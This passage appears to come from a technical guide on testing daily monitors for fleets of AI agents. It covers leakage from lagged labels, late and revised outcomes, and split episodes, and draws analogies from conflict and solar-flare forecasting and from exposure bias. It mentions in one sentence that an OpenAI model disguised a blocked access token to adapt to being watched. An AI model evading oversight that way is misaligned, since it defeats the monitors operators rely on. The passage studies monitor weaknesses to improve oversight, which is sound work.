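When the daily chance of failure, *q* = 1 − *s*, is small, the numerator is about 6*q* and the denominator about 7*q*, so the correlation is close to 6/7, or 0.857. At a daily failure rate of 0.99%, it is 0.853. Copying yesterday's label then gives an F1 of 0.86 and an AUC of 0.93. Both are better than in the running example, even though no past outcome in this fleet helps predict a failure. The scores are high because today's label and yesterday's share six of their seven days. Labels seven days apart share no days, so their correlation is zero.

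Record-keeping habits can have the same effect, though it is harder to calculate. If an incident ticket stays open until somebody remembers to close it, the labels stay at 1 until then, regardless of how long the failure lasted.

The intensive-care forms that Fracarolli and Riezler studied may contain persistence of this kind. Their data cover about six years on one surgical ward, with 29,715 pairs of consecutive days from 2,694 patients. An attending physician completes each form on a tablet that displays that physician's preceding entries. When an answer stays the same, the patient's condition may be stable or the physician may have accepted yesterday's answer without much thought, and the data cannot distinguish the two cases. An answer can also stay the same while the patient's condition changes, because someone who gets worse on two successive days has the answer "worsened" on both.

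The identity quoted earlier, which links a model's accuracy to that of copying, follows from splitting the entries into the share *c* that changed (3.81%) and the rest. With *G* and *E* as before, the model is right on a share *cG* of all entries because it forecasts the new answer correctly, and on a share (1 − *c*)(1 − *E*) because it correctly leaves the old answer alone. Copying is right on a share 1 − *c*. Subtracting gives

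*cG* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *E*) − (1 − *c*) = *cG* − (1 − *c*)*E*.

The table gives *G* and *E* for four of the forecasts that Fracarolli and Riezler tested.

| Forecast | Accuracy | Changed answers forecast correctly (*G*) | Unchanged answers forecast wrongly (*E*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 96.19% | 0 | 0 |
| Copy, with "new" becoming "acute" | 96.32% | 3.5% | 0 |
| Most common next answer | 96.34% | 7.2% | 0.13% |
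| Gated model | 96.09% | 4.4% | 0.27% |

The second forecast copies each present answer to the next day, except that it changes an organ failure marked "new" to "acute". The third predicts the answer that most often followed the present answer to that question in the training data. Neither uses any measurement from the patient. The gated model uses 107 clinical variables to set how far it departs from the second forecast on each question. By the identity, its correct departures from copying add 0.17 percentage points to accuracy and its wrong ones subtract 0.26. Its F1, averaged over questions, was still slightly higher than the second forecast's, by 0.0019 (95% interval 0.0006 to 0.0031), but that advantage depends on which hours of data the model received.

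### What counts as leakage

*Leakage in data mining* (Kaufman et al., 2012) defines leakage as introducing information about the target that should not be "legitimately available" to the model. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) defines it as a spurious relationship between inputs and target that arises from how people collected, sampled or processed the data. Test results are usually too good because this relationship will be absent where the model is meant to work. Kapoor and Narayanan found reports of leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. They also re-examined forecasts of civil war and found that, after they corrected the errors, complex models no longer outperformed decades-old logistic regression.

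Yesterday's outcome is a fair input under Kaufman and colleagues' test if the company knows it before the monitor runs, but a fair input can still make a forecast trivial. Kapoor and Narayanan describe a study that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether the patient took drugs for it. The model would not have that information for a new patient. It would have it for a patient whose prescription is already on file, but then there would be little left to predict. The seven-day label resembles the second case, because yesterday's label may well be available, but six of the seven days that determine today's label are already over. A forecast of whether a failure will begin in the next seven days would not overlap with the past in this way.

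### A label used two days too soon

Suppose staff need three days to confirm whether a deployment failed. The outcome for day 10 then reaches the files on the morning of day 13, just before the monitor runs. Months later, an engineer tests the copy rule on the completed records and gives it the previous day's outcome. The table follows one episode from day 10 to day 14.

| Day | True outcome | Input in the flawed test | Latest confirmed outcome |
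|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 12 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 13 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 14 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 15 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 16 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 17 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the flawed test, the copy rule catches four of the five failing days and raises one false alarm. But its input for day 11 is the outcome of day 10, which nobody confirmed until day 13. When it uses only outcomes already confirmed, the rule catches two failing days and raises three false alarms. Over the whole running example, its precision and recall both fall from 0.80 to 0.51. About 49% of episodes last three days or less, and in live use the rule would miss every day of these because they end before anyone confirms their first failing day.

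Live performance can be even worse. Many databases show a 0 until somebody enters a 1. If the live system looks up yesterday's outcome in such a database, it will always find a 0, so a monitor that has learned to copy that value will never raise an alert, and its F1 will drop from 0.80 in the test to zero in use.

The mistake is easy to make because a finished table has one row per deployment-day with the final outcome already filled in, and looking up the previous row takes one line of code. Without a record of when staff entered each value, the result looks ordinary. Kapoor and Narayanan note that people who build products often check for leakage by running a model live on a small scale, which would probably expose this error within days.

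Late labels also damage training. On the morning of day 71, staff have confirmed outcomes only up to day 68. If the engineer retrains the monitor on everything up to day 70, and unconfirmed days count as 0, the monitor learns from about 20 failing logs labelled as quiet. These are few, but they include the newest failures, which the monitor most needs to learn about. A third value, "not yet confirmed", avoids the problem. It is especially useful if grave failures get a quick verdict while doubtful cases wait for weeks, because the set of confirmed outcomes is then a biased sample of recent days. (Labels that exist only because an alert led someone to check are a separate difficulty, which belongs with retraining.)

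### Revised labels and overlapping windows

Staff may also change a label after entering it. On the intensive-care forms, "new" means that an organ failure first appeared within the preceding 24 hours, so it cannot be right on two consecutive days. Fracarolli and Riezler proposed changing the later entry to "acute", and the physicians agreed. The correction affected 27 entries, eight of them in the test set of 281,952. Those eight changes reversed the ranking of two methods by average F1, though the differences were tiny. Copying scored 0.8719 before the correction and 0.8705 after it, while the forecast that turns "new" into "acute" scored 0.8711 both times.

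Their correction did not leak information from the future, because it uses only the preceding day's record and somebody could have made it at the time. Revisions made after an investigation can leak such information. Suppose staff conclude on day 20 that a failure recorded as starting on day 8 really began on day 5. In the revised table, day 8 is a continuation and its lagged label is 1, but on day 8 the file still showed 0 for day 7. A fair test gives the monitor the 0 that the company had at the time and scores its alert against the revised outcome, which is the best account of what happened.

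The measurements that accompany a lagged label can leak as well. Each intensive-care form describes the 24 hours up to 14:00. In the usual set-up, the gated model received clinical data up to 08:00 on the day that period ended, so its input covered 18 of the 24 hours it was supposed to forecast. When Fracarolli and Riezler ended the input at the previous form's 14:00 instead, the model's F1 advantage shrank from 0.0019 to 0.0001, and the interval included zero. Its lead on changed answers fell from 0.94 to 0.16 percentage points but remained statistically distinguishable from zero.

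The overlap is leakage if the forecast is meant to predict at 14:00 how the next day will go, but it could be legitimate if the forecast is meant to anticipate what the physician will write about the day now ending. But every form in the data is timestamped 14:00 and none shows when the physician completed it, so nobody can work out afterwards when such a forecast would have been possible. A company that stores only the day an outcome refers to will have the same problem with its monitor.

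### Episodes on both sides of a split

To test a monitor, engineers usually train it on part of the data and score it on the rest. If they assign deployment-days to the two parts at random, they will split most episodes between them. In the running example, with 80% of days randomly assigned to training, a failing test day belongs to an episode of length *L* with probability 0.04 × *L* × 0.8^(*L*−1), since longer episodes contribute more days. The chance that the episode's other *L* − 1 days are all in the test set too is 0.2^(*L*−1). Multiplying the two probabilities and summing over all lengths gives 0.04/0.84² ≈ 0.057. So for about 94% of failing test days, the monitor has trained on another day of the same episode.

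If the logs of one episode resemble each other, for instance because the agent keeps repeating the same faulty command, the monitor can recognise the test day without having learned anything general about failures. Onset recall has the same problem, because about 76% of the onsets in the test set have a later day of the same episode in the training set. The monitor can therefore recognise the first day of a failure after training on the third, which would not yet have happened in live use.

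Two common ways of preparing data make this worse. Failures are rare, so engineers often duplicate them to give a model more examples. If they do this before splitting the data, copies of the same failing day can end up in both parts. Engineers may also give the monitor each deployment's failure rate over the entire record. In the two-group fleet, that rate would identify most of the poor deployments, but it would include outcomes from after the forecast date and even the outcome of the day being forecast. A rate computed only from outcomes confirmed by the forecast date would be a fair input.

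Keeping each episode whole may not be enough to prevent leakage. Fracarolli and Riezler found that an earlier split, by hospital stay, had put 24 patients in both the training and test data because some patients had more than one stay. They then assigned each patient to only one part. Kapoor and Narayanan regard dependence between training and test data as leakage unless the claim concerns cases that depend on the training data in the same way. A company that will use its monitor on the same 1,000 deployments can fairly let it learn which of them fail often, and should then split the data by time. If the company plans to sell the monitor to others, it also has to test it on deployments that were not in the training data. Under either plan, the 700 records of the Hugging Face attack would have to stay in the same part, which requires knowing that they had a common cause.

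### Data as they stood on the forecast date

Most of these errors disappear if the company stores two dates with every outcome, the day it describes and the moment it entered the files, and keeps old values when staff revise them. An engineer can then rebuild exactly the data the monitor would have had on any past morning. The same rule has to cover logs, incident notes and any averages computed from them. Kaufman and colleagues similarly recommend managing the data first and then applying a *learn-predict separation*, which keeps the information used for learning apart from the cases to be predicted.

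Training data must come before test data, with a gap between them. With a three-day delay, a monitor that starts on day 71 can have trained only on outcomes up to day 68, so a test that begins on day 71 has to leave out days 69 and 70. This gap reproduces live conditions, but some failure episodes will still span it. About ten deployments are failing when the training data end. On average, one of those episodes is still running ten days later, and only about 1% of such episodes are still running after 20 days.

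A 20-day gap would therefore remove nearly all the shared episodes, but it would use up a fifth of the record and test a monitor that is more out of date than the one the company would run. Keeping the short gap and excluding from the onset score any episode that began before the training data ended loses less. Neither measure helps with lasting differences between deployments. In the two-group fleet, a deployment's outcomes are as strongly correlated after 50 days as after one, so testing how the monitor would perform on unfamiliar deployments requires deployments that were left out of its training data.

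## What did other fields find when they scored first events separately?

Armed conflicts and large solar flares are rare and cluster in time, as AI failures do, so a forecast that the recent past will continue is usually right. Researchers in both fields have decades of records, and a few have scored first events separately from repeats. Forecasts based on past events did far worse on first events, and in one case using other information removed much of the difference.

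### Outbreaks after years of peace

Mueller and Rauh (2021), in *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*, forecast the outbreak of armed conflict one month ahead in more than 190 countries. They count a country as in conflict in any month with at least one battle-related death. Only the first month of each conflict, the onset, counts as an event, and they drop the later months from the data because predicting that fighting will continue is much easier. This leaves 2,112 onsets in about 56,000 country-months, or 3.8%.

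Mueller and Rauh compared three versions of a random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees. The history version uses three numbers: the time since the last month with any battle death, with at least 50, and with at least 500. The text version draws on more than four million newspaper articles, which a topic model (a program that groups words that tend to occur together) reduces to 30 topics such as terror, trade and politics. The forest uses each topic's share of the news about a country, now and in recent months. The third version uses both sets of inputs. Every month from 2005 to 2020, Mueller and Rauh retrained the forests on the data available at the time and forecast the next month.

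The table gives the AUC of each version, with 95% intervals. The "hard cases" are countries with no battle deaths in the previous ten years.

| Inputs | All onsets | Hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.84 (0.83–0.85) | 0.79 (0.72–0.86) |
| History | 0.92 (0.91–0.93) | 0.53 (0.44–0.63) |
| Text and history | 0.92 (0.91–0.93) | 0.79 (0.71–0.86) |

The score over all onsets, in the first column, doesn't show how much the newspaper text helps in the hard cases. Over all onsets, adding text from four million articles to a model based on three numbers about history doesn't change the score. In the hard cases, history alone predicts no better than chance, and the combined model's score of 0.79 comes entirely from the text.

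The 0.92 comes from relapses, not continuations, which Mueller and Rauh had already excluded. The risk of a new outbreak is close to 40% right after a conflict ends, about 0.5% after two years, and about 0.2% after ten. Almost 90% of all onsets come within two years of an earlier conflict.

These figures are enough to estimate the AUC of a crude rule that flags every country with a conflict in the past two years. If about 210 onsets came more than two years after the last conflict, at a monthly risk of 0.5%, there must have been roughly 42,000 such country-months, which leaves about 14,000 within two years. The rule would then catch 90% of onsets and wrongly flag about 22% of quiet months, giving an AUC of (1 + 0.90 − 0.22)/2 = 0.84, the same as the text model's. The history model presumably scores higher because it can also rank countries by how recently they were in conflict.

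The definition of an onset also matters here. With a threshold of one death, a war that pauses for a month counts as over, and the next death counts as a new outbreak. Mueller and Rauh get similar results for outbreaks with at least 50 deaths in a month, but for these they also give the model the current number of deaths, since low-level violence often comes before a larger outbreak. Similarly, if a company treats one quiet day as the end of a failure, a fault that shows up every other day counts as a new onset each time. A monitor could catch nearly all of these onsets from the previous two days' failures, without reading a log.

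The wide intervals on the hard-case figures suggest that the test years contain only a few dozen hard onsets, although the intervals for history and for the combined model do not overlap. The ten-year cutoff is arbitrary, and Mueller and Rauh call it extreme, so they tried others. They found that text predicts onsets better than history does when more than 30 months have passed since the previous conflict. When they forecast a year ahead instead of a month, the AUC was 0.96 over all cases and 0.73 in the hard ones.

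The combined model is as good as the better of the other two in both columns, so a forecaster does not have to discard history to find first events. Its decision trees tend to split on history near the top and on text near the bottom, so they can separate countries by how recent their last conflict was and then use the news to tell similar countries apart. Before a hard onset, newspapers wrote almost twice as much about terror as in peaceful months, and less about subjects such as trade and the economy.

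### Official flare forecasts against copying

Astronomers sort solar flares by peak X-ray brightness into classes, including C, M and X, each ten times as bright as the one before. The Space Weather Prediction Center, a US government office, publishes daily probabilities of at least one M-class and at least one X-class flare. Camporeale and Berger compared these forecasts from 1998 to 2024 with several simple methods, including copying the previous day's outcome. M-class flares occurred on 20.6% of the 9,828 days and X-class flares on 2.6%.

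The scores for copying flares match the copy rule's formulas. For M-class flares, copying had a recall of 0.57, which is *b*. The balance between beginnings and endings then gives *a* = 0.206 × 0.43 / 0.794 = 0.11, so *r* = 0.57 − 0.11 = 0.46. The formulas predict an F1 of 0.57, a true skill statistic of 0.46 and an AUC of (1 + 0.46)/2 = 0.73, which are exactly the values Camporeale and Berger report. For X-class flares, *b* is 0.21 and the predicted AUC is 0.59. They report 0.60, and rounding can explain the difference.

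The table compares the official one-day forecast with copying. To turn probabilities into yes-or-no forecasts, Camporeale and Berger tried two thresholds, 50% and the value that gave the highest true skill statistic (20% for M-class flares and 5% for X-class).

| Score | M-class, official | M-class, copy | X-class, official | X-class, copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 at 50% | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
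| F1 at tuned threshold | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| True skill at 50% | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| True skill at tuned threshold | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| AUC | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Camporeale and Berger conclude that the official forecasts do not outperform simple baselines. F1 gives this conclusion some support, and at the 50% threshold a rule with no underlying model detects 21% of X-class flare days, against 8% for the official forecast. But the official forecast is clearly better on AUC and the Brier score. Camporeale and Berger discount both metrics because flares are rare. That is a fair objection to the Brier score but applies less to AUC, since a forecast that gives every day the same probability has an AUC of 0.5 however rare flares are.

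The AUC comparison is unfair to copying for a different reason, which is that a yes-or-no rule cannot rank two quiet days as a probability can. Camporeale and Berger also tested an average of simple methods based on the number of days since the last flare, the sunspot number and persistence. Its AUC was 0.86 for M-class flares, almost the same as the official 0.87. For X-class flares it was 0.80, so the official forecast for those flares probably contains information that recent history and sunspot counts lack.

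They also take the low tuned thresholds as a sign that the official probabilities are badly calibrated, on the grounds that a well-calibrated forecast should do best near 50%. That is wrong for the true skill statistic. Extra alerts raise it whenever their precision exceeds the event rate, so a calibrated forecast should have its best threshold near 20.6% for M-class flares and 2.6% for X-class. The official forecast uses only certain round percentages, and the lowest one above 2.6% is 5%. The tuned thresholds are therefore about where they should be. Better evidence of poor calibration comes from comparing the X-class probabilities with what happened, because flares were less frequent than the forecast implied when it gave more than 20%. (Camporeale and Berger disclose that a chatbot wrote roughly 80% of their first draft, which is some reason to trust their tables more than their interpretation.)

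### The first large flare after a quiet month

Camporeale and Berger then looked at two situations that matter to astronauts: the first X-class flare after a long quiet period, and the days just after a flare, when mission planners want to know whether it is safe to go outside. In both, they counted a probability of 5% or more as a warning.

| | After more than 30 quiet days | One to three days after an X-class flare |
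|---|---|---|
| Flare days | 66 | 151 |
| Flare days with a warning | 56 | 150 |
| Quiet days | 6,992 | 614 |
| Quiet days with a warning | 1,257 | 576 |
| Overall chance of a flare | 0.9% | 19.7% |
| Chance of a flare after a warning | 4.3% | 20.7% |
| True skill statistic | 0.67 | 0.06 |

(The second column contains 765 days, almost exactly three times the number of X-class flare days, so it seems to count a day more than once if it follows several flares.)

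Copying would have caught none of the 66 flares that followed a quiet month. The official forecast caught 56, and a warning raised the chance of a flare by a factor of between four and five. Camporeale and Berger are alarmed by the ten misses and by the 22 false alarms for every flare caught. Both could be unacceptable for an astronaut, but they are compatible with real skill on first events, which the comparison of F1 scores does not show at all. Some of that skill probably comes from the 11-year solar cycle, just as seasons can raise a pooled score.

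After a flare, the forecast warned on almost every day, and a warning hardly changed the chance of another flare. The 5% warning threshold causes much of this, because when the average risk is about 20%, even an accurate forecast will rarely fall below 5%. To find out whether the probabilities separate dangerous days from safe ones after a flare, we would need their AUC on those days alone, or a higher threshold.

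Fleets of AI agents have the same problem. An alert threshold of 5% is reasonable for deployments with an onset probability of 0.2%, but a deployment that failed yesterday has an 80% chance of failing today and would almost always exceed it. An operator who uses one threshold for both groups will get continuous alerts about known failures, and may then raise the threshold until the monitor no longer alerts on new ones. It's better to set separate thresholds.

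### Nineteen methods on consecutive days

A single forecasting office may be bad at transitions, but *A Comparison of Flare Forecasting Methods. IV. Evaluating Consecutive-Day Forecasting Patterns* (Park, Leka and colleagues, 2020) examined 19 operational methods over the same two years, 2016 and 2017. In September 2017, a group of sunspots produced at least one flare of M-class or larger on each of seven consecutive days, which prompted the study. Many methods missed the first day. Some then raised their probabilities and caught the second, while others hardly changed theirs and missed that too.

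Park and colleagues sorted pairs of consecutive days by whether each had a solar flare, and checked which of the two days each forecasting method got right. With a 50% threshold, most methods missed the first day of M-class flaring and, almost as often, the return to quiet. With a threshold equal to the average flare rate, most caught long runs of flare days but also gave many false alarms before and after them. At either threshold, methods seldom got both days right when only one of them had a flare.

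In general, forecasts that were high or low on the first day tended to stay that way on the second, regardless of solar activity in between. This also happened in methods that do not use earlier flares as an input, so removing the lagged label does not guarantee that a monitor will react quickly. A monitor that uses logs as input can also react slowly if the logs change slowly.

Methods that used past flares did somewhat better overall on M-class flares. But using past flares made almost no difference to how well methods caught first flare days and first quiet days (2.1 against 2.0 out of 12 on a combined measure). The kind of solar data mattered more. Methods based on measurements of the sun's magnetic field scored 2.8 on this measure, compared with 1.8 for methods based on simpler inputs such as sunspot types. This agrees with Mueller and Rauh's finding that history helps most in predicting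 repeat events and fresh evidence helps most with first ones.

The agreement is weak support, though. The two years contain only 13 pairs in which an M-class flare day followed a quiet one, and even the better scores are at most a quarter of the maximum. The groups of methods also overlap. Forecasting centres with human forecasters also use simple inputs and past flares, so no comparison isolates the effect of any one choice.

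At the 50% threshold, every method missed the same four of the 26 M-class flare days. On each of these days, a single flare came from a region near or beyond the edge of the visible sun, where instruments on or near Earth could observe little of it. A better model can't make up for missing observations. For AI agents, the equivalent is an action that leaves no trace in the log the monitor receives.

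### The case for forecasting from history alone

In contrast to the evidence so far, which makes history look like a poor guide for forecasters, Chadefaux and Schincariol (2025) defend autoregressive models in *Endogenous conflict and the limits of predictive optimization*. These models predict future events only from recent past outcomes, and the copy rule is about the simplest of them. Chadefaux and Schincariol report that, across several countries and model specifications, such models match or beat more complex ones, and that structural variables often add little or make the forecasts worse. They attribute this to the nature of conflict, which they argue comes in bursts and depends much more on internal feedback and short-term adaptation than on slow-changing social and economic conditions.

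If they are right, conflict would show what Heckman called true state dependence, with each attack making the next more likely, and a model based on past attacks would be using a real cause rather than a substitute for one. A country's child mortality hardly changes between March and June, so it can't explain why fighting begins in June. There are also few outbreaks to learn from, so every extra variable makes a model more likely to fit noise.

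Mueller and Rauh's own results support much of this. They tried adding political institutions, conflicts in neighbouring countries and child mortality to their model, and separately the prices of 60 commodities weighted by each country's exports. Neither set improved it consistently. Many of these variables are published years late, and statisticians revise some of them afterwards, which can cause leakage. A count of recent deaths has fewer of these problems. Someone placing emergency food supplies next month needs to know where violence is likely, whatever the reason, and most of it will be where there was violence last month.

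The claim that more complex models add little is open to dispute, even for total risk. *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (2025) presents conflict models that consistently beat benchmarks based on conflict history when forecasting up to a year ahead. The differences in overall scores were small because most of the values to be forecast are zero, but a simulation experiment indicated that the improvements were meaningful and came from conflict-affected regions. Information other than conflict history may therefore help even where that history is most useful.

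Mueller and Rauh's 0.53 is compatible with Chadefaux and Schincariol's main claim. An autoregressive model with a short memory gives the same forecast to every country that has been at peace for ten years, so its AUC among them is exactly 0.5. This barely lowers its overall accuracy, because these countries account for so few outbreaks. Chadefaux and Schincariol's argument therefore concerns total risk, while Mueller and Rauh's hard cases concern first outbreaks. The two overlap when all onsets are counted, and there Mueller and Rauh also find that adding news to conflict history does not significantly improve forecasts.

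Researchers disagree about what follows. Chadefaux and Schincariol recommend "epistemic modesty" and describe autoregression as suited to systems that resist control. Mueller and Rauh want to prevent the first outbreak because it so often leads to repeated violence. Mueller and Rauh (2022) estimate that acting before conflict breaks out would save over US$1 trillion even if interventions are relatively ineffective, and US$13 trillion if they are effective. These estimates come from a stylized model and depend on its cost assumptions. The forecasting result doesn't depend on those assumptions, and an AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.53 from history, is hard to reconcile with the broad claim that nothing beyond history helps. The narrower claim that structural variables don't help could still hold, because they usually can't change within a day as the news can.

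How useful a forecast is depends on the decision it informs. Rauh, Seimon and colleagues (2024), in *‘If You Only Have a Hammer’*, model a policymaker who faces a recurring risk and can act early to prevent violence or late to de-escalate it. An autoregressive forecast is well suited to the late action but gives almost no guidance on where to act early in peaceful countries. Humanitarian agencies often have to decide before a crisis begins, so the UN's OCHA Centre for Humanitarian Data (2022) recommends that conflict models focus on shifts such as an onset or an increase in intensity.

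### What applies to AI failures

An AI operator also has two decisions to make: how many staff to assign to failures already on file, and which apparently healthy deployments to investigate. An autoregressive forecast may be enough for the first, but the second requires evidence from the deployments themselves.

In the fleet with ten defective deployments, the monitor's high onset recall hid the first failures it missed. The conflict records show that relapses can dominate real data too. If 90% of the running example's 198 onsets were relapses, only about 20 would be first failures. An operator can check for this problem by plotting the monitor's performance against days since the last failure, as Mueller and Rauh do with months since the last conflict. The estimate for first failures will be rough. If a monitor catches 12 of 20, the 95% interval is 60% plus or minus about 21 percentage points.

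The size of the drop from repeats to first events won't carry over from these fields to AI monitoring. Conflict and flare forecasters predict future events, whereas a daily monitor usually looks for a failure that is already under way and may have left clear evidence in the log. First failures might therefore be much easier to detect than first outbreaks are to predict. Tests on truncated records, such as *PreAct-Bench*, are closer to forecasting.

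The fleet also changes faster than what these studies observed. Mueller and Rauh could wait for ten years of peace because countries last that long, and Camporeale and Berger had 26 years of data on the same sun. A company may replace the model behind its agents within months. A long record with no known failures under the old model is then weak evidence about the new one, and every deployment may become a hard case on the day of the update.

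Both fields also have records that don't depend on the forecast. Satellites measure the sun's X-rays whether or not anyone has issued a warning, so Camporeale and Berger could count the ten flares that the official forecast missed. Records of battle deaths are less complete, but people report deaths whether or not anyone predicted a war. A company whose staff investigate only after an alert has no count of the failures its alerts missed, so its score for first events will be too high.

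The sun also doesn't adapt to being watched, but the OpenAI model did when it disguised a blocked access token. If agents can do this, a monitor's performance on past first failures may overstate how well it will detect the next ones, even if the company carefully separates first failures from repeats.

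## What happens when a monitor runs on its own past alerts?

An engineer who tests a monitor on old records can give it the previous day's true outcome for every deployment. In live use, the monitor often has only its own alert from the day before, so its mistakes become part of its input. A monitor that flags four in five failing days in testing may therefore flag little more than one in three in live use.

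### From 82% to 36%

Suppose a monitor reads logs poorly. If its input shows no failure yesterday, it catches a failure today with probability *d* = 0.1. If its input shows a failure yesterday, it alerts on every further day of that failure. We assume for now that it recognises every recovery and never raises a false alarm.

In the test, the input is the true outcome. A share *b* of failing days are continuations, and the monitor flags all of them because the input already shows the failure. The other failing days are onsets, and it flags a tenth of those. Its recall is

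*b* + (1 − *b*)*d* = 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 82%.

In live use, the monitor has to catch an episode once before its input is any help. Let *C* be the probability that it ever flags a given episode. It catches the failure on the first day with probability *d*. If it misses, the failure continues with probability *b*, and the monitor is back where it started. So

*C* = *d* + (1 − *d*)*bC*, and so *C* = *d* / (1 − *b*(1 − *d*)) = 0.1 / 0.28 ≈ 36%.

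The monitor also flags 36% of failing days. In the two-state model, the expected time left in a failure doesn't depend on how long it has lasted, so an episode has five days left on average when the monitor catches it, counting that day. Averaged over all episodes, the monitor therefore flags 5*C* days out of five. In the running example, flagged failing days fall from 812 in the test to 354 in live use, and 127 of the 198 episodes end without an alert.

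| Chance of catching an unflagged failure each day (*d*) | Recall with true outcomes | Recall with its own alerts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 0% |
| 0.02 | 80% | 9% |
| 0.1 | 82% | 36% |
| 0.3 | 86% | 68% |
| 0.6 | 92% | 88% |

With *d* = 0, the monitor is the copy rule, which never raises an alert in live use because it has no first alert to repeat. With *d* = 0.6, the difference between old records and live use almost disappears. Onset recall equals *d* in both settings because the input on the first day of a failure is always 0. Onset recall measured on old records therefore holds in live use, unlike ordinary recall.

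Using its past alerts raises the share of failing days a monitor flags from 10% to 36%, but doesn't help it detect more episodes. With or without this memory, a monitor with the same *d* would flag 36% of episodes at some point.

Even 36% is optimistic, because it depends on the monitor having an independent chance of catching the failure each day. If an agent repeats a faulty command that the monitor missed on Monday, the monitor will probably miss it on Tuesday too. Suppose the monitor can detect one episode in ten and can never detect the rest. Its recall in live use is then 10%, but the test still gives 82%.

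A false alarm can also cause another the next day. Suppose the monitor wrongly flags 0.5% of healthy deployments when its input is 0 and 80% when its input is 1. In the test, it raises about eight correct alerts and six or seven false ones a day, a precision of 55%. In live use, each false alert becomes the next day's input, so false alerts last five days on average. A typical day then has about 27 false alerts and fewer than four correct ones, and precision falls to about 12%.

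### True histories and generated ones

Neural networks that write text one word at a time have the same problem. In training, the network predicts each word from the true words before it, but in use it has only the words it has produced. Researchers call this mismatch *exposure bias*. *MemDLM* (2026) measures it as the ratio of a model's loss (its average error) on its own predictions to its loss on true context. The corresponding ratio for the monitor's misses is 64% to 18%, or about 3.6.

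The closest parallel to persistent failures comes from speech recognition. In *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015) trained networks to label each short slice of a recording with one of 180 sound states. A state usually lasts for several slices, so the previous label is a good guess at the next. The table gives the share of slices the networks labelled wrongly.

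| Past labels used in training | Error with true past labels | Error with its own past labels |
|---|---|---|
| Always true | 15.0% | 46.0% |
| Mixed, at least half true | 19.8% | 42.0% |
| Mixed at first, then only its own | 34.3% | 34.5% |
| Always its own | 34.6% | 35.8% |

(The first column of errors comes from validation recordings and the second from separate test recordings.)

The network that did best with true labels did worst without them. Bengio and colleagues think it relied too much on the labels and too little on the sound. The mixed rows use their remedy, *scheduled sampling*, which randomly gives the network either the true previous label or its own previous output at each step of training, with the share of true labels falling over time. Training only on the network's own output worked in this case, but on image captions it lowered a score for overlap with human captions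 from 28.8 to 11.2, while scheduled sampling raised the score to 30.6.

*How (not) to Train your Generative Model* (2015) calls scheduled sampling a "symptomatic treatment", and *SOAR* (2026) reports that it only partly closes the gap. One difficulty with text is that the next word of a training sentence may make no sense once the model's own words replace the real ones before it. Monitors don't have this difficulty, because today's outcome is the correct answer whatever alert the monitor raised yesterday. An engineer can therefore run the monitor through the old records day by day, feed it its own alerts, and train it on the true outcomes. This works only if the alerts would not have changed what happened or which outcomes staff recorded (see the section on retraining).

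Small errors can also accumulate. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite a sequence task by Kääriäinen in which a model with error rate ε on true histories makes an expected

*T*/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(*T*+1)) / (4ε) + 1/2

mistakes over *T* steps on its own output. With an error rate of 1%, that is about 29 mistakes in 100 steps instead of one. The formula describes a sequence in which a mistake makes every later output wrong until a second mistake happens to cancel it. The monitor's misses don't accumulate in this way, because every episode ends and the next one gives it a new chance.

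Ross and colleagues propose DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, for systems that learn by imitating an expert. An engineer trains the system on the expert's behaviour, runs it, asks the expert for the right action in every situation the system reached, adds the answers to the training data, and repeats. Under suitable conditions, total mistakes then grow in proportion to the number of steps, *T*, rather than to its square.

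A system can perform worse with a record of its own history than without one. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) reports results by Wang and colleagues for a simulated car whose controller learned from an expert's demonstrations. With a record of the car's past positions, the controller predicted the expert's driving better on held-out data. But when driving in simulation, it averaged 6.5 collisions with the record and 3.4 without it, though both figures varied widely between runs. De Haan and colleagues think the controller confused cause and effect, as when a controller learns to brake only if the brake light is already on.

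Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, reject that explanation because the learner could observe every relevant variable. They argue that the learner relies on inputs that predict well in the expert's data but behave differently once the learner produces them. They expect plain imitation to work if the model is flexible enough and has enough data. This would not help a monitor trained on true lagged outcomes, because in live use it receives its own past alerts instead, and no amount of data on true outcomes can show how often those alerts are wrong.

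Newer systems still fail this way. *Aero-VPA* (2026) trained a controller for a simulated drone on expert flights and included the last command among its inputs. The controller chose the expert's manoeuvre 98% of the time on 5,000 held-out moments of expert flight, but it completed none of 60 missions when flying on its own. Swapping the last command for one from another moment changed its output by 0.85 metres per second, while swapping the camera image changed it by 0.01. When the designers withheld the last command, the controller copied the drone's measured speed instead.

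One round of DAgger raised the drone's success to 38 of 180 missions, or 21%, and no later version did better. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026) suggests this may be because training a model on its own output removes errors in familiar situations but not in those absent from the training data. A separate safety program that kept the drone away from obstacles raised success to 52%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) found that language models also make more mistakes when earlier turns contain their own errors.

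### Weak evidence adds up

A monitor can still have reason to use information from the past. Spencer and colleagues note that controllers often need their past actions to behave smoothly. Past information is also useful to a monitor because several days of weak evidence can add up to strong evidence.

Let *q* be the monitor's probability that a deployment was failing yesterday, given everything it knew then. Before it reads today's log, the probability that the deployment is failing today is

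*π* = *a*(1 − *q*) + *bq* = *a* + (*b* − *a*)*q*.

The *likelihood ratio* of today's log, *L*, is how many times more probable such a log is from a failing deployment than from a quiet one. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of failure by this ratio:

new odds = *L* × *π* / (1 − *π*).

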